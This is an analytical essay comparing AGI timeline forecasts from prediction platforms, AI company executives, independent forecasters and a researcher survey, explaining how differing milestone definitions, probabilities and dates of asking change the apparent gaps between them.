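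The question did not resolve by January 2026, the forecasters' median date. This is only weak evidence against them, because half of all good median dates should pass before the event happens. But the miss shows a problem with fixed tests. If Mollick's count is right, AI had done most of what the question was meant to measure, and the resolution date depended on its performance in a video game.

These swings affect the comparison with executives. Metaculus's date is three years later than Amodei's 2027, but its October 2025 median was six years later, so a writer who quotes a page nine months out of date can double the gap.

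### Markets that pay out on an announcement

Kalshi, a market where people bet real money, has a contract on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI, and the contract doesn't require anyone to check what the system can do. Under the rules given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must say officially and explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count. News organisations, company filings or the company itself can confirm the announcement.

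In June 2026, market prices implied a 64% chance of an AGI announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. That puts the 50% date before 2029, whereas Metaculus's median for general AI a month later was late 2030. These dates could differ even if traders and forecasters agreed completely about the technology, because a company can announce AGI without having a system that can assemble a model car, which Metaculus's question requires.

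The prices are also strange as a forecast of capability. They implied about a 19% chance of an announcement in 2029 if no company had announced AGI by the end of 2028 (7 of the remaining 36 percentage points), but only about a 7% chance in 2030 if none had by the end of 2029 (2 of the remaining 29). It would be surprising if AGI became so much less likely to arrive after another year of research. Traders may have expected companies to either claim AGI soon or lose interest in the term, though prices in small markets with distant payouts can also be unreliable.

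Solflare's contract *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* depends on OpenAI alone. Its April 2026 prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030, so its 50% date was 2030 or later. Part of the difference in prices between this contract and the other must come from the other allowing more companies to make the claim, and part may come from the two months between the prices.

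Public declarations of AGI don't necessarily settle these contracts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's Astra had achieved AGI. It was his third such declaration, by Roytburg's count. Because Nvidia didn't develop Astra, his post wasn't an announcement that Nvidia had achieved AGI, and it wouldn't count as a developer's statement on Metaculus. Brockman does work for OpenAI, but his remark about "the AGI era" was a personal view, and he made no claim about the Metaculus tests.

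Manifold's dates are later. Its copy of the general AI question had an "expected" year of 2036 in April 2026. An expected year is an average, which a few very late possibilities can pull well past the median. For example, with an 80% chance of 2031 and a 20% chance of 2060, the median is 2031 but the average is almost 2037. Manifold's 2036 may therefore reflect much the same view as Metaculus's dates of 2032 and 2033 that spring.

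Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves only when an AI system can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and its expected year was 2046 in May 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the 2036 date, because the Metaculus definition of general AI requires a Turing test and three other things. The traders on *AGI When?* may have had a much harder test in mind. But only 23 people had traded on the copy of the Metaculus question, against about 1,100 on the Turing test market, and the two groups may not have compared their forecasts.

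### Using a platform date in the comparison

The Metaculus date for general AI is most useful as a limit on the dates for HLMI. Forecasters who expect general AI in 2030 should, if they are consistent, expect HLMI in 2030 or later. Researchers who expect HLMI in 2047 should likewise expect general AI by 2047 at the latest. If both groups dated the same milestone, and their views hadn't changed since they answered, the researchers' date would be at most about 16 years later than the forecasters'. The difference in milestones may therefore have exaggerated this part of the headline gap, but it shouldn't have understated it. The survey's respondents might not be consistent enough for this limit to hold, since they put "all occupations" decades after "all tasks".

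There is no such limit for powerful AI. If robotics is the main obstacle to the Metaculus milestone, its forecasters would date powerful AI before 2030, perhaps as early as Amodei does. If long independent work and original research are harder, they would date it later, and the three-year gap would understate their disagreement with him. So although the platform's date falls between those of executives and researchers, this can't show that its forecasters hold a middle view about any one milestone.

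The weakly general date is a poor substitute for any of the other milestones because it may depend heavily on one Atari game. The announcement contracts forecast only when a company will be willing to claim officially that AGI has arrived, so they are the closest match to executives' claims that it has.

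## What executives mean by "powerful AI" and "AGI"

Most company heads who give a date for AGI say little about what would count as AGI. Amodei, by contrast, published a long definition of "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated it in full in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He has kept the same milestone while changing his dates for it, so his forecasts are easier to compare with other people's than those of any other executive.

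### Amodei's definition

A powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It has all the tools of a remote worker, such as a keyboard, video and the internet, and uses them more skilfully than the most capable people in the world. It can work alone on jobs that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when a good employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

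Powerful AI has to meet a higher human standard than HLMI, but over a narrower range of work. For example, it might be able to design an excellent robot electrician but be unable to wire a house until someone built the robot.

The definition doesn't mention price, but the millions of copies imply a low cost per copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the computers cost $20 billion a year to run and hold two million copies. Each copy would then cost $10,000 a year and, at ten times human speed, do about ten years of human work in that year. Powerful AI would probably also meet HLMI's cost condition for desk work.

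### From "could" to "expect"

The wording of Anthropic's forecasts has varied much more than its definition of powerful AI. In its March 2025 submission to the US government, which was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Its blog post announcing the submission was firmer: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic credited this view to Amodei's 2024 essay, but Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer.

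In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a later essay from 2026, Amodei says powerful AI is "likely" if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two. These laws are the long-standing pattern by which AI improves predictably as developers use more computing power.

| When | Where | Date for powerful AI | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | 2026 at the earliest | "could come" |
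| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could emerge" |
| March 2025 | The same submission | By January 2029 | "will be built during this Administration" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| January 2026 | Amodei's essay | Within one to two years | "a decent chance" |
| January 2026 | The same essay | Within the next few years | "a very strong chance" |
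| Later in 2026 | Amodei's essay on policy | Within a year or two | "likely", if scaling laws hold |

One to two years from January 2026 means 2027 or the start of 2028, and the later essay points to 2027 or 2028. The October 2026 round-up's range of 2026 to 2027 for Amodei probably repeated his older dates. Using 2028 instead of 2027 as the executive date only narrows the headline gap with HLMI from 20 years to 19. The difference matters more to anyone who plans to check in spring 2027 whether Amodei was right.

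Amodei also made a broader forecast in the January essay, that AI will surpass people at "essentially everything" within a few years if it keeps improving exponentially. Taken literally, this is close to HLMI and suggests a date of around 2029. But he had just been discussing cognitive skills, so he may not have meant to include physical work such as plumbing.

### Greenblatt's three tests

In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* As far as he knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official AGI date. Its co-founder Jack Clark had confirmed a similar forecast that September. But Greenblatt didn't know of anyone else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI so soon, so the forecast may reflect the views of only a few people there.

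He began by settling which system the forecast was about. Anthropic might have been dating the weakest system that deserves the name "powerful AI", with Amodei's essay describing a more advanced one. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, because the submission to the government gave nearly the same description alongside the date. He then worked out what such a system could do in place of people:

1. AI research and development. AI could do all or virtually all of this work, and progress without human help would be at least about as fast as it would have been with human researchers. The comparison holds computing power and data fixed.
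2. Remote scientific work. In most relevant fields, AI could take over virtually all the research that people do remotely at any one company, once it had the background knowledge. It wouldn't have to do this at every company at once.
3. Remote office jobs. AI could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might not be enough computers to do them all at the same time, but Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough for more than a quarter of such work in America.

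He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but gave Anthropic until the end of June. If AI obviously can't do *any* of the three things by the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong.

It is much easier to avoid failing this test than to meet Amodei's definition. If AI could run an AI laboratory by June but was no use to a chemist, Greenblatt wouldn't call the forecast clearly false, but it wouldn't be right either. He expected the first claim to be the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. The other two could take longer, because AI would have to learn how each workplace operates and a company might delay releasing its best system.

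The conversion also depends on how Greenblatt read some vague passages. Amodei's "tasks that take hours, days, or weeks" might refer to how long a person would need or how long the AI works. These readings describe very different systems, because an AI working at 100 times human speed could finish nearly two years of human work in a week. Greenblatt also considered whether an AI as clever as a Nobel Prize winner might still lack the variety of minds in a large company, so that it could do any single job but not replace the whole staff. He set this reading aside because it doesn't fit Amodei's summary of powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

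### The timetable behind the 6%

Greenblatt gave powerful AI about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027. To show why, he wrote out what would have to happen first, starting from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known month-by-month scenario in which AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real AI in October 2025 was about four months behind the scenario. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027, 27 months of the scenario's progress would have to happen in about 17 months, so he compressed the timetable to about 60% of its length.

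| Date | What AI would be doing at a leading AI company |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Making research engineers 1.8 times as fast; completing most day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Making them almost 3 times as fast; completing most two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Making them about 5 times as fast; completing most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Doing virtually all research engineering |
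| February 2027 | Doing virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Reaching the level of powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. His forecast for the end of 2026 was much like the table's row for March, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically able to do tasks that take nearly a day.

His main reason was that the timetable ran far ahead of existing trends in AI's abilities. He thought only a major breakthrough could close the gap, and that such breakthroughs happen roughly once a decade. He also doubted that powerful AI would follow soon after automated engineering. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times as fast, overall AI progress might be only about 70% faster, because engineering is just one part of the work. The last few skills that AI lacks could also be especially hard to teach. He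 thought the wait between automated engineering and powerful AI could be one to four years, though he had some sympathy for the view that it would be short.

Greenblatt isn't a sceptic about powerful AI, despite the 6%. In the same post he called AI at least this capable plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, which puts his median date no later than about November 2035. He read some of Anthropic's statements as implying a probability above 50% and others as implying 25% or so, and he assumed 50% for the sake of argument. On that assumption, Anthropic's median date was at most about nine years before his. Both dates refer to the same milestone, so the gap comes from a disagreement about how fast AI would improve, not from different definitions of AGI.

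### Replies and revisions

Some readers of the post thought Greenblatt had underestimated the pace. One argued that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every three and a half months rather than every seven. Greenblatt answered that he expected a doubling time of about five and a half months, and that Anthropic's date would require one of less than a month.

Another reader checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely a pattern is to continue from how long it has lasted. The rule gives a trend that has held for six years a 7/8 chance of holding for a seventh and, if it does, an 8/9 chance of holding for an eighth. The chance of it holding for both years is therefore 7/9, which leaves a 2/9 chance, or about 22%, of a break within two years. If half of all breaks are upwards, the chance of progress faster than the trend is about 11%, and only some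 of those cases would be fast enough to produce powerful AI by early 2027. The calculation uses no information about AI except how long the trend has lasted, but it suggests that 6% was a plausible estimate.

Others wondered whether Anthropic still believed its date, because its reported revenue projection for 2028 was $70 billion, which seems low for a company that expects to run a "country of geniuses". This is weak evidence, because companies have good reasons to give investors figures they are confident of beating.

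In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he reversed much of that cut, raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Several new models had beaten his expectations, and AI had begun to complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided that it could easily check its own work. He still found that AI had poor research judgement, which was improving more slowly than its other abilities.

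The same post gives a better idea of his median date for powerful AI. He expected "AI R&D parity", the point when a leading company would lose less by firing all its human AI researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020, in early 2031. His median for AI that beats top experts at essentially all remote work was about three and a half years later, in 2034. Powerful AI, as he had interpreted it, should come between the two, which would put his median roughly four to seven and a half years after Anthropic's date of early 2027.

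In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided much stronger evidence for short timelines. METR tests AI systems and their effects, and Anthropic had given it unusual access. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarised the main finding, which was that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast over the year to October as in the year before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

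Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. For progress to double mainly through better algorithms, the algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes about four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12.

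Greenblatt's timetable for Anthropic had engineers working five times as fast by September 2026, while his own forecast was 1.75 times by December. Cotra's figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers all research work and his cover only engineering. But if her estimate is roughly right, progress in 2026 has been closer to what Anthropic's forecast required than to what Greenblatt expected. He had said that if the first half of 2026 kept pace with the timetable, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, with a median at the start of 2031. In the title of a later post, listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he says he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the Mythos model really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. The 6% is therefore probably out of date, but 15% would still be far below even odds.

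Other forecasters have moved further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. That milestone is at least as demanding as powerful AI, so they should think powerful AI is at least as likely by then. This roughly matches Amodei's view in January 2026, when he saw "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years. In a round-up of reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that many people remain unconvinced.

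Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion. The forecasters who have moved towards Amodei's date did so largely because of data from his company, so their agreement is not fully independent support for it. AI also hasn't yet passed Greenblatt's first test, which requires it to manage virtually without human researchers, because researchers who work ten times as fast with AI are still doing part of the work.

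### Hassabis and Legg

Hassabis's standard for AGI, human-level cognition, sounds lower than Amodei's but may not be. Kanchwala reports that Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what physicists knew in 1911 has to come up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. Hardly anyone else alive then could have done it, so if AGI requires passing this test, his standard is at least the level of a Nobel Prize winner. He may instead regard passing as one convincing demonstration among several.

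Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. Lockwood, who keeps notes on such predictions, records that Hassabis earlier expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. At that time Amodei was talking about 2026 or 2027, at least three years sooner. Amodei's date has since slipped by about a year, to 2027 or 2028. The two ranges now overlap, mostly because Hassabis expects AGI sooner than he did before.

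Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, is unusual in giving a probability, and has long put the chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50%. He defines Minimal AGI roughly as an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. This is a far lower standard than rediscovering general relativity. Legg and Hassabis may therefore have quite different systems in mind, even though Legg's date of 2028 is close to Hassabis's 2028 or 2029.

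### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken confidently about AGI but not precisely. In an interview recorded in Lockwood's notes, he said of achieving AGI that "we basically know what to go do", a remark that gives no date. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues counted him among three company heads who had predicted AGI within five years, or by about 2030. By then he had also said that OpenAI was aiming beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but it isn't clear from Altman's remarks whether his prediction used that definition.

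Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more useful date in late 2025. Redwood Research quotes him as saying that OpenAI's internal goal was to automate AI research by March 2028. This is close to Greenblatt's first test, which AI would pass in February 2027, about 13 months earlier, under his timetable for Anthropic. But Pachocki called the dates "goals" and warned that they might be quite wrong, so March 2028 may be earlier than he would forecast.

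Musk's milestone is the vaguest of the group. He says that AI will be smarter than the smartest humans, but not in which fields or how long it must be able to work alone. It is unclear whether winning every mathematics competition would be enough, or whether the AI would have to run a company better than he does. He had earlier forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed. His current date of 2026 or 2027 is one to two years later. Todd found a milder version of this pattern among company leaders in general, with events they expected within six months tending to take six to 18 months.

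### A range of dates for a range of milestones

The definitions differ most in how good the AI has to be and how much it has to do.

| Milestone | Physical work | Share of tasks | Human standard | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Only through machines it controls | Most relevant fields | Better than a Nobel Prize winner | Hours, days or weeks |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Left out | A broad range of mental abilities | Human level, perhaps Einstein's | Not stated |
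| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Left out | Typical mental work | A typical person | Not stated |
| AGI (OpenAI's charter) | Not excluded | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | "Highly autonomous" |
| Smarter than humans (Musk) | Not stated | Not stated | Better than the smartest people | Not stated |

None of these definitions sets a limit on cost. Like HLMI, they concern whether a system exists, not whether anyone adopts it. They differ from HLMI mainly in that most leave out physical work and none covers every task.

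Whether every executive has dated something easier than HLMI depends on what "human workers" means in HLMI's definition. If machines have to beat the best worker at every task, HLMI includes outdoing Nobel Prize winners at their own research, and in nearly any realistic case it should come no earlier than powerful AI. If they only have to beat ordinary workers, machines could in principle reach HLMI before powerful AI, while the best scientists still outperform them. Legg's milestone is easier than HLMI on either reading.

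Executives' dates also vary more than the phrase "the executive date" suggests. Brockman thinks the AGI era has begun, Musk says 2026 or 2027, Amodei's recent statements point to 2027 or 2028, and Hassabis says 2028 or 2029. All four run leading American or British laboratories. Lockwood records an older prediction by the head of the Chinese company Baidu, who said AGI was more than ten years away, which would put it in the mid-2030s or later. He may have changed his mind since, as Hassabis did. But his prediction shows that someone can run an AI company without expecting AGI soon, and articles that contrast "executives" with "researchers" are usually about a few people who do expect it soon.

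Physical work is probably the most important difference between these milestones and HLMI. A researcher could accept 2028 for powerful AI and still expect HLMI in 2047, if robots needed another 19 years to learn every manual job, including wiring houses. Amodei would find that hard to believe, because he expects powerful AI to speed up robotics and perhaps to design its own robots. Nineteen years seems a long time for that work if powerful AI provides the equivalent of millions of brilliant engineers working at ten times human speed or more.

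## How many years separate one milestone from the next

Comparing Amodei's date for powerful AI with the researchers' date for HLMI requires an estimate of how long the world would take to get from one to the other. The conversion itself is simple. Take a source's date for its own milestone, then add the years thought to separate it from a later milestone, or subtract them to reach an earlier one:

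converted date = original date + separation

If an executive expects AI to master office work in 2030 and manual work five years later, the executive's date for all work is 2035.

The best sources for the number of years between milestones are people who have dated several at once, because their dates rest on the same assumptions about chips, money and research. Separation here means the difference between two median dates, which can be very different from the median wait. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely. AI masters office work in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and manual work in 2029, 2042 or 2042 respectively. The median dates, 2032 and 2042, are ten years apart, but the waits are one, ten and two years, so the median wait is two years.

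### Forecasters who date several milestones

Metaculus's medians for weakly general and general AI, September 2027 and November 2030, are a little over three years apart. The general question's robotics test probably accounts for much of that gap, though its Turing test is also harder. In October 2025 the gap was more than five and a half years. Almost all of the change since then came from the general question's median, so any date converted from one milestone to the other using last year's gap now needs correcting.

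The platform also asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. The median answer is 28, and the middle half of the forecast runs from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, gives January 2030. That is ten months before the median date for general AI, a system that can pass some exams, hold a conversation and build a model car. The platform's forecasts may be inconsistent because only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI, or because adding a median wait to a median date doesn't necessarily give the median date of the later milestone.

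The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, arranges its milestones more deliberately in sequence. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), the milestone from the RAND review, covers virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all such tasks. TED-AI is the closest of these to powerful AI, because it leaves out physical work and compares AI with people near the top of human ability.

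| Forecast | Automated coder | TED-AI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, January 2026 | Early 2032 | January 2035 | About 3 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2033 | About 3 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | About May 2028 | Early 2029 at the latest | Under 1 |

Lifland's January forecast for TED-AI comes from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). His April forecasts come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved his dates for both milestones about a year and a half earlier.

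Kokotajlo's August date for the automated coder, May 2028, is a rough calculation from estimates he gave in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He thinks AI already makes software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast. The extra speed (the speed-up minus one) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months at five months per doubling. A reader commenting on the update noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group's later Q3.5 update suggests that some of its members now have even earlier dates.

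Much of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's gaps comes from their estimates of how fast AI will improve at "research taste", roughly the knack of choosing experiments worth running. Kokotajlo expects faster improvement. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April post, Lifland explained that the group's model, run with Kokotajlo's estimates, puts one year between the automated coder and superintelligence. With Lifland's estimate for research taste in place of Kokotajlo's, the gap is 1.75 years.

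The gap between Lifland's own dates has also changed. Before July 2025 he got his date for TED-AI by simply adding a year to his date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. By January 2026 he put about three years between the automated coder and TED-AI. The model, run with his estimates, gave about six, but he moved its coder date a year and a half later and its TED-AI date a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's later stages were too slow because it left out AI's effects on chip design and the wider economy. That correction is reasonable, but it means that one forecaster's judgement halved the model's gap.

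Starting dates can be even more sensitive to a model's assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the AI Futures model could move the date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter controls whether AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, grows faster than exponentially. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures group added two other methods in August, based on engineers' productivity and AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates.

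### From thinking to making things

TED-AI and powerful AI can both exist while people still do most of the world's manual work, so reaching HLMI takes a further step. In *AI 2027*, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. Lifland told Filan (2026), in the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that in the scenario robots start building more robots in 2028 and the AIs can survive without people by 2030. That is a gap of about three years at most, though it comes from a scenario rather than a forecast of medians.

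Cotra's sequence is slower. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in automating any industry. At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep producing something without people. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow the industry more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. She guesses that AI research will reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year.

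She applies the same stages to making AI, which includes mining, chip factories and power plants. Supremacy in making AI would require such varied physical skills that she thinks people would be useless at any physical job with a measurable result. This is the closest of her milestones to HLMI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Her estimate for supremacy in AI research is about five years, which leaves about five more for the physical side. HLMI would come somewhat later, because AI could keep itself running while still being worse than people at nursing or roofing.

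Researchers in the ESPAI survey expect much longer gaps. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely AI would be, once HLMI exists, to become vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within 30. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 24 years. Under Kokotajlo's parameters, superintelligence arrives one year after automated coding.

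These numbers differ so much largely because forecasters disagree about how much AI will accelerate its own development. If AI can do AI research, it can speed up the work that leads to the next milestone, and every later gap shrinks. Kokotajlo and Cotra expect this effect to be very strong. The median researcher gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct, but put only a 20% chance on technological progress speeding up dramatically within two years of HLMI. The gap between milestones is therefore also a forecast, and it tends to depend on the same beliefs as the date it is used to convert from one milestone to another.

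### The job of AI researcher

The survey's nearest equivalent to Amodei's milestone is the job of AI researcher, which involves little physical work and is where the feedback would start. Matching on this job should be fairer than matching on HLMI, so one might expect a smaller gap.

The gap between milestones grows. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do the job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. Those dates are 10 and 20 years after the survey, so the percentages are most likely raw medians from the half of respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years, which is the format that produces later dates. The 2047 date for HLMI combines answers from both formats.

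In the same question format, the probability within 20 years for AI researcher falls between the 30% for HLMI and the 2% for FAOL. The combined curves also put automation of the job later than HLMI, so the gap to an executive date of 2027 is more than 20 years. It is hard to estimate how much more from two low percentages. A constant rise of half a percentage point a year would reach 50% in 2123, but this extrapolation is too crude to use as a forecast.

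Two forecasts from outside the survey put this milestone much earlier. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, reaches 99% automation in about 2032. The typical survey respondent gave less than a 10% chance that an AI researcher's job could be automated by about 2033.

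There are good reasons to discount the researchers' answer. They gave it in 2023, before AI agents were doing much research, and they may overestimate the difficulty of their own work because they know it so well. Their answer is also inconsistent with their earlier date for HLMI, although the HLMI date may be the mistaken one. Their view has moved closer to Amodei's, since AI researcher was the only one of the four named occupations with an earlier date in 2023 than in 2016.

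### One conversion, worked both ways

This comparison treats Amodei's 2027 for powerful AI and the researchers' 2047 for HLMI as median dates for now. We can convert Amodei's date to HLMI by adding the years that physical work would take, or convert the researchers' date to non-physical work by subtracting them. With Cotra's five years, the first conversion moves Amodei's date to 2032, and the second moves the researchers' date to 2042. The gap is 15 years either way, as long as both conversions use the same separation.

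The gap between non-physical work and HLMI affects the comparison when Amodei and the researchers each use their own estimate of it. Amodei's broader forecast of about 2029 for something close to HLMI puts the two milestones two years apart. The researchers' gap has to come from their forecasts for single tasks, which put house wiring before publishable mathematics. If physical tasks aren't the last ones AI learns to do, excluding them doesn't bring the date forward, and the researchers' date for non-physical work stays at about 2047.

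| Common milestone | Separation used | Amodei | Researchers | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2 years (Amodei) | 2029 | 2047 | 18 |
| HLMI | 3 years (*AI 2027*) | 2030 | 2047 | 17 |
| HLMI | 5 years (Cotra) | 2032 | 2047 | 15 |
| Non-physical work | 5 years (Cotra) | 2027 | 2042 | 15 |
| Non-physical work | None (researchers' task forecasts) | 2027 | 2047 | 20 |
| Superintelligence | 1 year for Amodei (Kokotajlo), 24 for researchers (their own) | 2028 | 2071 | 43 |

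On these figures, physical work accounts for at most about five of the 20 years. The last row is the least reliable, since it uses a straight line between two medians, and Kokotajlo's year starts from the automated coder instead of powerful AI. It still shows that for later milestones, people who forecast early dates add a year or two per milestone, while researchers add decades.

Converting between milestones may also require multiplying the time remaining rather than adding years. Cotra warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. In January 2026, mid-2027 was a year and a half away. Doubling or tripling that puts Amodei's HLMI date in 2029 or 2030, 18 or 17 years before the researchers' date. But the researchers' HLMI date was 24 years away when they gave it, and dividing that by two or three puts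 their powerful AI date in 2035 or 2031, only eight or four years after Amodei's.

Direction matters greatly with ratios, unlike with fixed separations. Cotra's rule concerns short forecasts, and there is little reason to think it holds for one of 24 years. Still, the idea behind it is plausible, because someone who expects slow progress should also expect longer waits between milestones. A fixed separation of five years may be too short for researchers and too long for Amodei. The optimistic result is hard to square with researchers' forecast for the automation of their own job, a mental milestone that they dated later than HLMI.

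### Two yardsticks without dates

A common milestone would need no conversion if everyone forecast it directly. Two well-known frameworks offer candidates, although neither includes a date.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, sets the standard at the cognitive ability of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics, vision and long-term memory, and gives each 10% of a total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The standard is measurable, but the total can mislead, since a system with 90% and no lasting memory would be a very poor employee. Even a system with a full score would fall well short of a Nobel Prize winner's ability, and the tests don't require weeks of independent work. The standard would make a decent common milestone for Legg's "Minimal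 AGI" but a poor one for powerful AI or HLMI.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) grades AI by the percentage of skilled adults it matches or beats across most non-physical tasks. "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Legg's milestone fits somewhere near Competent, and powerful AI and TED-AI are at least Virtuoso. HLMI doesn't fit on the scale, because it includes physical work and a limit on cost.

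Virtuoso AGI is the better candidate for comparing researchers with Amodei because it sets roughly the same standard as his and leaves out robots. Its definition is vague, though, because it refers to "most" tasks and the framework has no agreed list of them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's April post made the same complaint about "virtually all" in the definition of TED-AI, comparing it to predicting when spaceships will go "almost" as fast as light. The last few per cent of tasks could take longer than all the others, so a survey that used Virtuoso AGI would have to name the tasks or state the percentage.

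## Comparing dates at the same probability and the same time of asking

The conversions between milestones treated Amodei's 2027 and the researchers' 2047 as current median dates, which is only approximately right. Amodei may not have meant a 50% chance by 2027, and the researchers answered in 2023.

In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues put the survey's 2047 next to "central estimates in the 2030s" from prediction markets and from models that project trends in computing power. These are all middle-of-the-range dates, so the probabilities roughly match, but the survey answers were already more than two years old.

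Comparisons with executives' dates often match neither the probability nor the time of asking. Amodei's "as early as 2026", written in October 2024, is 21 years before the survey's 50% date of 2047 but only one year before its 10% date of 2027, which is a much closer equivalent.

### Reading an executive's date as 10%, 25% or 50%

Grace and colleagues published 10% and 50% dates for HLMI. Adamczewski gives two more points on their curve, 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, and 80,000 Hours puts the 25% point at about 2032. The gap between the survey's date and an executive's therefore depends on which of these points we use.

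| If the executive's year is a | Researchers' year at that probability | Gap from 2027 (Amodei) | Gap from 2029 (Hassabis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | 2027 | 0 | −2 |
| 20% date | 2031 | 4 | 2 |
| 25% date | About 2032 | 5 | 3 |
| 50% date | 2047 | 20 | 18 |

Fifteen years of Amodei's 20-year gap come from the step between 25% and 50%. The comparison therefore depends much more on whether an executive means a 25% or a 50% chance than on whether they mean 10% or 25%.

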